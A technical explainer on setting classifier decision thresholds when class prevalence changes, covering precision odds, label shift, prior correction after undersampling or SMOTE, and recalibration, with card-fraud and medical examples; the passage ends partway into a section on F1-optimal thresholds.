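# Choosing Classifier Decision Thresholds for Different Goals When Class Ratios Change

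## What a threshold does, and why the share of positives matters

A binary classifier is a program that sorts items into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest card payments, or patients with and without a disease. By convention, the class that someone is looking for is called positive and the other negative, so a tumour counts as a positive. Most classifiers give each item a score, and a separate rule turns the score into an action. The decision threshold is the score above which the bank blocks the payment or the clinic calls the patient back; below it, they take no action.

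*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. Most of the work in machine learning goes into the estimate. The threshold is a single number that anyone can change after training, yet in fraud detection it determines how many frauds get through and how many honest customers have their cards blocked. The right value depends on the operator's goals and on prevalence, written π, which is the share of positives among the items. Prevalence often differs between training data, test data and live use.

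### Four outcomes

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) works through an example with twenty items. Suppose the items are patients, ten sick and ten healthy, and the classifier flags six of the sick and four of the healthy. Each patient then falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 6 true positives | 4 false negatives | 10 |
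| Healthy | 4 false positives | 6 true negatives | 10 |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity and engineers often call the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 6/10 = 0.60. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 4/10 = 0.40. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is the share of negatives that it does not flag, here 0.60. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are positive. Six of the ten flagged patients are sick, so precision is also 0.60.

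F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is again 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. With recall at 0.80 and precision at 0.04, the ordinary average would be 0.42, but F1 is below 0.08.

Recall uses only the sick row of the table and the false-positive rate uses only the healthy row, while precision uses a column that includes both groups. This difference causes most of the trouble with changing class ratios.

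### Raising the threshold

The next table shows what happens at different thresholds. It is based on invented scores that agree with the counts above at a threshold of 0.5.

| Threshold | Sick flagged | Healthy flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
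| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A higher threshold can remove patients from the flagged group but never add any. The number of sick patients stays at ten, and the number of healthy patients doesn't change either, so recall and the false-positive rate can only fall or stay the same. In a prostate test described in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, raising the cutoff lowers recall (sensitivity) from 99.6% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 97% to 84%.

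Precision has no such guarantee, because raising the threshold removes both sick and healthy patients from the flagged group. It usually improves, since a useful classifier gives most of its high scores to sick patients, so the healthy ones drop out faster. But in the table, the only patient with a score above 0.9 is healthy, and precision drops from 0.80 to zero. Small numbers are one cause of such drops, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) describes another that more data will not fix. At the strictest thresholds, precision depends on how often positives and negatives get extreme scores and on how common each class is, and its limit can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if a few honest payments get higher fraud scores than any fraudulent payment, the highest-scoring payments will all be honest.

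### Precision as odds

The link between precision and prevalence takes three lines to derive. Take n items with prevalence π.

- True positives: n × π × recall
- False positives: n × (1 − π) × false-positive rate
- Precision / (1 − precision) = true positives / false positives

The last line holds because precision is the true share of the flagged items and 1 − precision is the false share. Dividing the first line by the second cancels n and leaves

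**precision odds = prevalence odds × (recall / false-positive rate)**

where the odds of a share p are p / (1 − p). This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, and Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, both give equivalent formulas for precision itself, and Williams remarks that the ability to predict precision at a new class ratio seems not to be well known.

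The precision of a classifier with recall 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 depends heavily on prevalence. Recall is 40 times the false-positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is positive by 40. At 50% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 40, and precision is 40/41, or about 0.98. At 5%, they rise from 1/19 to about 2.1, and precision is about 0.68. At 0.1%, they rise to only about 0.04, and precision is also about 0.04. At that prevalence, 100,000 items include 100 positives, of which the classifier flags 80, and 99,900 negatives, of which it flags 1,998. That is about 25 false alarms for each true positive.

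The prostate test is the opposite case, with a recall of 0.98 but positive results that are only weak evidence of disease. Its false-positive rate at the higher cutoff is 0.84, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by less than 1.2. If 30% of the men tested had the disease, 33% of those who tested positive would have it.

When positives are rare, lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision more than raising recall can. Raising recall from 0.80 to its maximum of 1 would multiply the precision odds by only 1.25, while halving the false-positive rate would double them. If a higher threshold on the strong classifier lowers recall to 0.50 and the false-positive rate to 0.002, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate becomes 250.

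| Prevalence | Precision, lower threshold | F1, lower threshold | Precision, higher threshold | F1, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The lower threshold has the better F1 when positives make up 50% or 5% of the data, and the higher one has a far better F1 at 0.1%, even though the classifier is the same in every row. Similarly, Brabec and colleagues point out that the F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse when only the prevalence changes, which also lets a careless or dishonest evaluator pick a ratio at which the classifier they favour wins.

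### Two curves, and what a score means

Each threshold produces one pair of recall and false-positive rate, called the operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these points for all thresholds, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply along the left edge before it bends right, while random scores give a straight diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1.0 for perfect ones. The ratio in the odds identity is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the operating point.

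The precision-recall curve plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. It starts on the left at the strictest threshold, where it is often jagged because the classifier has flagged only a few items, and then slopes down to the right. It ends at a height equal to the prevalence, because flagging every item makes precision equal to the share of positives in the data. Random scores give a flat line at that height, which Saito and Rehmsmeier put at 0.5 for balanced classes and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives.

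So one ROC curve corresponds to many precision-recall curves, one for each prevalence. This makes ROC curves convenient for comparing classifiers across datasets but poor at conveying workload. A false-positive rate of 0.02 looks excellent, almost on the left edge of the plot, whether it means one false alarm in forty flags or 25 false alarms for every real find. Brabec and colleagues add that much of the AUC can come from false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept. They advise stating the class ratio with every precision-recall curve, since the curve has little value without it.

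Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves the curves unchanged but alters calibration. Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that about 20% of the items with a score of 0.2 are positive. The usual calibration plot groups items by score and shows each group's share of positives against its average score. Calibrated scores lie along the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. With calibrated scores from any model, a threshold of 0.2 means that the operator acts on every item with at least a 20% chance of being positive. However, calibration holds only for the prevalence at which someone checked it.

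### When the share of positives changes

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. An outbreak may have made pneumonia more common without changing how an infected lung looks on an X-ray. This is called label shift, where the prevalence changes but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) also calls it "prior probability shift" and "target shift".

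Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same at a fixed threshold, as Lipton and colleagues prove. The classifier sees only the X-ray, so if the X-rays of sick patients have the same mix of appearances as before, the same share of them will score above the threshold. The same is true of healthy patients. Precision changes because the flagged group now has a different mix of sick and healthy patients, and F1 changes with it. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's twenty-item example, changing the mix from ten positives and ten negatives to five and fifteen gives three true positives and six false ones at the same rates. Recall stays at 0.60 and the false-positive rate at 0.40, but precision falls from 0.60 to 0.33 and F1 from 0.60 to 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, stays at 0.60, so it does not reflect the change.

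The stability of the two rates has a practical use. The share of items that a classifier flags must equal

recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

and an operator who knows the two rates can solve this for π without labelling a single new item. If the classifier with recall 0.80 and false-positive rate 0.02 flags 5% of a week's patients, the prevalence that week is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. Lipton and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of classes and prove that the estimate converges on the truth as the data grow. It fails if recall equals the false-positive rate, in which case the flags carry no information.

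The label shift assumption can be wrong. It suits diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, but it is less safe when the mix of cases within a class changes along with the prevalence. For example, a specialist clinic sees a higher share of sick patients than a family doctor does, and their disease tends to be more advanced, which makes it easier to detect. Recall may therefore be higher at the clinic, and the identity does not account for this.

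### Three class ratios

A classification problem has separate class ratios in its training data, its test data and live use, though developers often speak of only one. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition in which eleven teams built systems to spot early cancer in images of the gullet. The patients had Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet's lining that raises the risk of cancer. The public training set held 158 positive images and 2,937 negative ones, about one positive in twenty images. The hidden test set held 3,232 positives and 23,176 negatives, about one in eight. The organisers expected one positive to a hundred negatives in routine check-ups, so they scored the entries at that ratio by keeping all the negatives and repeatedly drawing small samples of the positives. Several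 entries ranked the images well, but most had low precision.

The choice of class ratio can greatly change precision. By the identity, an entry with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 would have a precision of 0.56 on the test images as collected, but 0.08 with one positive per hundred negatives.

The training ratio instead affects the scores. Williams writes the log odds that a probabilistic classifier assigns to an item as the log of how many times more likely the item is among positives than among negatives, plus the log of the training ratio. Adding positives to the training data, or dropping negatives, therefore raises every item's log odds by the same constant. The order of the items stays the same, and so do the ROC and precision-recall curves on a given test set, but a threshold of 0.5 now gives a different operating point. An operator can undo the shift with a formula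 known as prior correction. This describes an ideal classifier; a real one learns from a limited sample and may also rank items differently after the training ratio changes.

The number of false alarms the operator's staff will face depends on the live class ratio, which is often unknown in advance. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore uses separate symbols for the prevalence in the dataset and the prevalence in use, and represents uncertainty about the conditions of use with a probability distribution.

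### Choosing the number

Many developers never choose a threshold. In scikit-learn, the standard prediction command labels a case positive when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, and the library's guide describes such fixed rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". A threshold of 0.5 makes sense when the scores are calibrated for live use and a missed positive is exactly as bad as a false alarm. If one error is worse than the other, a different threshold is better. In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold was about 0.02.

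The default threshold of 0.5 can also distort comparisons between models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses language models' guesses about each variable's effect to steer simple statistical models. At 0.5, this method appeared to improve F1 by 0.089 over the baseline, but the gain vanished once the baseline had its own threshold. The apparent gain came from where the scores fell relative to 0.5.

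Choosing a threshold requires data the model was not trained on. A model tends to overfit its training data and give the positives there higher scores than new positives will get, so a threshold that catches 90% of the training positives will catch fewer in use. The scikit-learn guide warns against tuning the threshold on the training data for this reason.

Reporting results on the same data used to choose the threshold is a subtler mistake. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression test, with 44,503 participants, treated the pool as the population, and drew 1,000 simulated studies of each of several sizes from it. In each simulated study, they picked the cutoff that maximised sensitivity plus specificity and measured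 accuracy at that cutoff in the same sample. With 100 participants, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, although the best cutoff for the population was 8, and the reported sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high on average. With 1,000 participants, it was still 1.8 points too high. When they fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average error was under one point at every size. Specificity estimates were little affected in either case. Only a tenth of the participants had depression, so a study of 100 people had about ten positives on which to estimate sensitivity, and the search for the best cutoff favoured cutoffs that happened to do well on those ten.

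The rule is to fit the model on one set of data, choose the threshold on another and report results on a third set used in neither step. RARE25 followed this rule. Teams could try their systems on a validation set once a day for three months, then submit once to the hidden test set.

These held-out sets do not need the live class ratio, but they do need enough items of each class. Brabec and colleagues argue against thinning a test set to match the live ratio, since thinning discards items that help to measure recall or the false-positive rate, and the formula can convert precision to any prevalence afterwards. They also prove that the error in precision, at any prevalence, is no larger than the larger of the relative errors in the two rates, so an evaluator who knows both rates to within 20% of their values knows precision to within 0.20. That accuracy is hard to reach at strict thresholds,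 because a false-positive rate of 0.002 on 1,000 negatives amounts to two false alarms, and another sample could easily have produced one or four.

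## Card fraud: what changing the class ratio of the training data does

The best-known public dataset on card fraud holds 284,807 payments, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent, or one fraud to about 578 honest payments. The data come from Andrea Dal Pozzolo's research on fraud detection in Brussels. For privacy, 28 of the columns are combinations of the original variables, and only the time and the amount remain readable. Musayev (2026) notes in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* that hundreds of papers report results on this dataset, with F1 scores for the fraud class ranging from about 0.70 to above 0.98.

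A program that called every payment honest would be right 99.83% of the time, and a model trained on such lopsided data can end up doing nearly the same. Many developers therefore change the class ratio of the training data first, usually to 1:1. Undersampling keeps every fraud and a random few of the honest payments. Oversampling adds frauds, either copies of real ones or artificial ones. Class weighting keeps the data unchanged and makes each misjudged fraud count more during training. Undersampling is the easiest to analyse. On the card data it would leave 984 payments and discard the other 283,823.

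### What undersampling does to a score

If 1% of 100,000 payments that look identical to the classifier are frauds, the group contains 1,000 frauds and 99,000 honest payments. Balancing the card data keeps every fraud but only a share β = 492/284,315, or about 0.00173, of the honest payments, which leaves 1,000 frauds and about 171 honest payments in this group. Frauds make up 85% of the group in the balanced data, so a well-trained model will give these payments a score of 0.85.

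For any true probability p, the same count gives

**score after undersampling = p / (p + β(1 − p))**

In 2015 Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, derived this from Bayes' theorem. They assumed only that a payment's chance of staying in the training data depends on its class and on nothing else about it, which is true of random deletion. Solving for p gives the way back from a score s:

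p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

On the balanced card data, the two scales compare as follows.

| True probability of fraud | Score after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.17% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.985 |
| 50% | 0.998 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the model trained on balanced classes flags every payment with a fraud probability above 0.17%, that is, every payment more likely than average to be fraudulent. About 19 in 20 payments that score 0.97 on this model are legitimate.

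The formula is simpler in odds, because undersampling just divides the odds of fraud by β. The same reasoning works for any two prevalences:

**odds at the new prevalence = score odds × (new prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)**

This is prior correction, which is exact only under label shift. After balancing, the training odds are 1 and the live odds are 492/284,315, so the correction multiplies the odds of every score by 0.00173, which subtracts about 6.4 from the log odds. Logistic regression computes the log odds as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the correction changes only the constant, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*.

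### A rocket engine at two fault rates

Prior correction also applies without resampling, when the live prevalence differs from the training prevalence. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) built a detector for faults in the motors that move a space launcher's engine valves. They trained it on simulated data with three kinds of fault and one healthy state in equal amounts, so 75% of the training samples were faulty, compared with 15% in their final test. This shift raised the detector's expected calibration error from 0.04 to 0.44. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the actual share of positives across the groups of a calibration plot.

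If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should act when the true probability exceeds 0.5, or odds of 1. The training odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3 and the live odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176, so the correction multiplies the score odds by 0.176/3, or 1/17. True odds of 1 therefore correspond to score odds of 17, which gives a threshold of 17/18, or 0.94.

Basora and colleagues give a threshold of 0.83. They use the formula r/(r + r′) from the literature, where r is the class ratio in training and r′ the class ratio in use, and put in the proportions: 0.75/(0.75 + 0.15) = 0.83. With the odds, 3 and 0.176, the formula gives 0.94. The mistake is easy to make because "class ratio" can mean either the share of positives or the ratio of positives to negatives. A score of 0.83 has odds of 5, which become 5/17 when corrected for the class ratio in use, so at that threshold the operator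 would act on a 23% chance of a fault.

Their own trials give some support to the higher number. When they raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92, false alarms fell from 21 to 1, while the share of missed faults rose from about 30% to 40%. The comparison is rough because their detector adds up successive scores before raising an alarm.

Label shift also fits this case poorly. The false-positive rate rose from 3% in the first test to 6% in the final one. Basora and colleagues attributed this to the change in prevalence, but under label shift the false-positive rate does not depend on prevalence. The 3% came from only two false alarms, so chance may explain part of the rise. The healthy cases had also changed. One type of valve movement appeared in the final test only in healthy form, and the calibration problem disappeared when the researchers removed it. They also doubt that anyone could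 estimate the share of faults in real flights, which a correction for prevalence would require.

### When the order of the scores changes

In theory, undersampling does not change the order of the scores, but in practice the model learns from 984 payments instead of 284,807, so its estimates vary more from one sample to another.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues asked whether undersampling could ever make up for this loss. Their idea was that it spreads out some probabilities and squeezes others together. If two items have nearly equal true probabilities, random error can easily put them in the wrong order, and spreading them apart makes this less likely. The amount of spreading is the slope of the undersampling formula:

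slope = β / (p + β(1 − p))²

Undersampling improves the ranking of cases with probabilities near p if this slope is larger than √(νₛ/ν), where ν and νₛ are the variances of the model's errors before and after undersampling. The ratio νₛ/ν is above 1 because training on less data increases the variance.

On the balanced card data, the slope of the score against the true probability of fraud is 578 for payments that are almost certainly legitimate, falls to 1 at a probability of about 4%, and is below 0.01 at 50%. Payments with true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% get scores of 0.37 and 0.54, while payments at 50% and 60% get 0.9983 and 0.9988. Undersampling may therefore rank low-risk payments better but rank those at the top of the list, where the bank decides what to block, less accurately.

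In a simulated task with 5% positives, the researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could check the order directly. They trained on 1,000 samples of 1,000 items each. After full balancing, the condition held for 89% of the test items, and among those the rank correlation with the true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. In a second task with 25% positives, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.79 where the condition held and fell from 0.90 to 0.87 where it did not. On real datasets they had to use another model's estimates in place of the true probabilities, so that evidence is weaker. The share of items that stood to gain ranged from under half to over 80%, and they concluded that there was no reason to balance the classes by default.

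The analysis assumes that a model's errors are equally large across the probability scale. That is doubtful, because estimates near zero usually vary much less than estimates near the middle. On the log-odds scale, undersampling shifts all estimates by the same constant without spreading them apart, so if a model's errors were equally large on that scale, undersampling would only reduce its training data.

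Large gains in ranking are rare on real data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published medical models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, once on the original data and once after each of three kinds of balancing. Undersampling clearly raised the AUC in one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million readings, 1.85% of them positive. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19. We would expect this from the slope, since the AUC gives most of its weight to the many low-scoring items and the precision-recall curve depends on the top of the list, but one dataset is too little to confirm it.

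### Class weights and SMOTE

Class weights have the same effect on an ideal model as undersampling, but without discarding data. If each fraud counts w times in the training penalty, as if the data held w copies of it, a true probability p becomes a score of wp/(wp + 1 − p). This is the undersampling formula with β = 1/w. On the card data, weighting frauds by 578, copying each fraud 578 times, and undersampling to balance the classes all shift the scores by the same amount. The same prior correction should undo all three.

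SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, makes artificial positives. It picks a real fraud and one of the other frauds nearest to it (usually from the closest five), then places a new fraud at a random point on the line between them. To balance the card data, it would have to make about 577 artificial frauds for every real one, all on lines between the same 492 real frauds. Some of these could land among honest payments. Andersen and colleagues warn that interpolating between medical records can produce patients who could not exist.

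Prior correction assumes that the frauds in the training data look like real frauds, which may not hold after SMOTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the correction on gradient-boosted decision trees trained with SMOTE. It raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one dataset it more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes what positive examples look like as well as how many there are.

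The results of Andersen and colleagues suggest another reason. They report a calibration intercept, which is roughly how far a model's log odds are off on average. By the formula, balancing the training data should shift the log odds by the log of the number of negatives per positive in the original data. The table compares this prediction with the overestimate they measured, in log odds. The same models were off by 0.2 or less when trained on the original data.

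| Task and model | Predicted shift | Undersampling | Copied positives | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 3.18 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 3.03 | 3.16 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Undersampling shifts the scores by about the predicted amount every time. SMOTE does so for logistic regression but falls far short for boosted trees, as does even plain copying of positives in intensive care. A likely cause is that a flexible tree model can isolate the added positives in small regions and leave the scores elsewhere almost unchanged. The correction would subtract 3.03 from scores that had moved by only 0.36, making them far too low. In Liu's experiment, SMOTE raised the calibration error of gradient boosting only from 0.082 to 0.089, so there was little shift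 to undo. Liu did not run the correction on models trained with copied positives, which would have shown which explanation is right.

### Is rebalancing worth it?

At the default threshold of 0.5, rebalancing usually raises F1. In *Balancing the Scales*, Abdelhamid and Desai (2024) ran 15 kinds of model on 30 real datasets in which 1% to 15% of the items were positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the average F1 was 0.556 for untreated models, 0.594 with class weights and 0.605 with SMOTE. Tuning the threshold of the untreated models instead gave an F1 of 0.617, although the difference from SMOTE was not statistically significant. The AUC stayed between 0.862 and 0.866 in all four setups. Tuning a threshold cannot change a model's AUC, yet the AUCs of the tuned and untreated setups differed by 0.003, so gaps of this size are noise.

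Basora and colleagues saw the same thing in a single run on their rocket data. Recall was 67% or 68% and precision was between 94% and 96% whether they used class weights, undersampling, copied items, SMOTE or a moved threshold. The calibration error was 0.04 with the moved threshold and 0.14 with each of the other methods. In both studies, most of the benefit of rebalancing came from moving the operating point, which can be done by changing the threshold alone.

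Musayev's August 2026 study combines SMOTE with a tuned threshold, so it can show whether SMOTE adds anything beyond tuning the threshold. Musayev kept separate data for fitting, for choosing the threshold with the best F1 and for testing. The models were logistic regression, random forest (many decision trees that vote), gradient boosting and a small neural network.

On the card data, a random forest with a threshold of 0.5 and no rebalancing had the best F1, 0.861. Tuning the threshold gave 0.859, while class weights lowered F1 by 1.7 points and SMOTE lowered it by 2.3. For logistic regression, tuning raised F1 from 0.721 to 0.767, while SMOTE lowered it by 9.2 points.

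SMOTE did improve the ranking for gradient boosting. Without treatment, the model had an F1 of only 0.589 and an AUC of 0.791. With SMOTE and a tuned threshold, these rose to 0.842 and 0.972, and changing the threshold alone could not have raised the AUC. The tuned threshold after SMOTE averaged 0.984, far above 0.5, as expected when balancing has inflated the scores. Musayev used standard settings and did not adjust them, so a better-configured model might not have needed SMOTE.

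The second part of the study covers 2,025 models fitted to 45 other tasks, which have between 1.5 and 178 negatives per positive. On average, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 over the untreated model at a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold alone raised it by 0.059, so SMOTE added less than 0.02.

| Model | F1 gain from tuning alone | F1 gain from SMOTE and tuning | Difference |
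|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 | −0.039 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 | −0.021 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 | −0.009 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 | +0.135 |

After threshold tuning, SMOTE helped only the neural network. Random forest had gained nothing from tuning on the card data, but it gained more than any other model on this dataset. Musayev's main conclusion is that even a carefully measured result from one dataset may not hold on another.

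Musayev also grouped the gains from tuning by class ratio.

| Negatives per positive | Tasks | Average F1 gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 4 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | 16 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | 7 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | 6 | +0.100 |
| Over 100 | 12 | +0.045 |

Musayev suggests that the gain shrinks at extreme ratios because the validation data contain too few positives to find a good threshold, and that this explains the result on the card data, where the ratio is 578 to 1. The study does not test this directly, and its tasks provide the weakest evidence at extreme ratios. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, including every task with more than 40 negatives per positive, and the other 15 come from only three sources (handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine). Musayev requested ratios of up to 1,000 to 1 from the data generator, but the most extreme task had a ratio of 178 to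 1. The generator, from scikit-learn, assigns 1% of labels at random by default. If Musayev left this on, it would explain the lower ratio, and most of the positives in the most imbalanced tasks would be randomly labelled examples that no threshold could separate from the negatives.

The main case against rebalancing is that it worsens calibration. Across their ten clinical datasets, Andersen and colleagues found that the three kinds of balancing lowered the median AUC by only 0.002 to 0.01, and the change for undersampling was not statistically significant. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (0 or 1), rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In the undiagnosed diabetes data, where 4% of people were positive, undersampling left the AUC of a boosted-tree model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving everyone a score of 0.04 would have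 produced a Brier score of 0.038. The study tried only 1:1 balancing, and the researchers note that milder ratios might do less harm.

Andersen and colleagues summarise two sets of simulations that reached similar conclusions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) simulated logistic regression and found that undersampling, copying and SMOTE all made the models strongly overestimate risks without improving their ranking. Moving the threshold could produce any gain in sensitivity that these methods did. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods and found that uncorrected models were always at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones.

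Much of this dispute comes from different goals. A bank that only needs to block the 100 most suspicious payments a day can use inflated scores, because only their order matters. A bank that weighs the chance of fraud against the amount at stake needs real probabilities, so if it rebalances the training data, it then has to correct the scores. The evidence favours starting with the original data and tuning the threshold. Rebalancing is worth trying for neural networks, for models that fail outright on rare positives, and for datasets so large that training on all the negatives takes too long.

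### Repairing the scores

Developers who have rebalanced the training data but need probabilities can use prior correction or recalibration. Recalibration fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities on held-out data with the live class ratio. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Liu's June 2026 study measured how much rebalancing damages calibration and how well that damage can be repaired. It tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive, using ten random repeats. The average calibration error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst case was a yeast dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 items, where undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

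Liu blames this mainly on the size of the training set, since balancing left only about 50 items. As a control, Liu trained the same kind of model on a random balanced sample of the same size and got an error of 0.397. This sample had the same changed prevalence as the undersampled data, so the control cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of prevalence. A sample of 50 items at the original ratio of 70 to 1 would have kept the prevalence fixed, but it would contain less than one positive on average. A better test would apply prior correction to the undersampled model's scores and measure how much error is left.

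The change in prevalence alone could produce an error of this size. A model trained on balanced data that had learned nothing would score every item at about 0.5, and with 1.4% positives its calibration error would be 0.486. Calibration error also rises when there is plenty of data. On Liu's dataset of 8,000 adults, undersampling left about 3,000 training items, and the error still rose from 0.022 to 0.123. In the diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, which has about 1,800 positives, the scores moved by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. The tiny sample probably did add to the error in the yeast data, because a better-trained model would have given most negatives scores well below 0.5.

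Recalibration worked well on Liu's SMOTE models. Platt scaling cut their average error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025, both lower than the error of the untreated models. But Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the study does not show that recalibration would fix the undersampled yeast model. Liu reports that the AUC fell by a negligible 0.002, from 0.850 to 0.848, but this compares the recalibrated SMOTE models with the untreated ones. SMOTE alone had reached 0.867, so recalibration, which used 30% of the training data, erased SMOTE's entire gain in AUC.

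Phelps and colleagues proved that ordinary Platt scaling cannot correct a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. Platt scaling assumes that the true log odds increase linearly with the score, but after undersampling they increase linearly with the log odds of the score. Converting the scores to log odds before fitting the same curve solves the problem.

They compared the methods on simulated data with known probabilities. One setting is fairly close to the card data. It has 100,000 items for recalibration, of which 0.22%, or about 220, are positive. The table gives the typical error of the corrected probabilities in hundredths of a percentage point. On this scale, the average true probability is 22.

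| Behaviour of the undersampled model | Prior correction | Platt scaling on scores | Platt scaling on log odds | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Scores too close to 0.5 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Scores too close to 0 or 1 | 88.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Nearly right, with random errors | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |

No method beats prior correction if the model is perfect, but prior correction does very poorly if the model is overconfident, because it passes on all the model's errors. Carriero and colleagues found that standard recalibration could not fully repair their rebalanced models, and some of the gaps in this table show how that can happen. Platt scaling on log odds was the best method in every row except the first. Phelps and colleagues, who had more positives to learn from, got better results for overconfident models with a more flexible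 curve on the log odds, and they recommend this version when nobody knows how the model errs.

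## Card fraud: thresholds for F1, precision, review capacity and money

A bank with well-calibrated scores still has to decide which payments to stop. It may want the best F1, few wrongly stopped customers, a workload its investigators can handle, or the smallest financial loss. Each goal leads to a different threshold on the same scores.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and its model gives each payment one of five calibrated scores. The last three columns give the results if the bank flags that row's group and every group above it.

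| Group | Score | Payments | Frauds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 0.62 | 0.775 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.0002 | 99,250 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

### The half-F1 rule

Flagging groups A and B gives the best F1. In counts,

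F1 = 2 × frauds caught / (payments flagged + all frauds)

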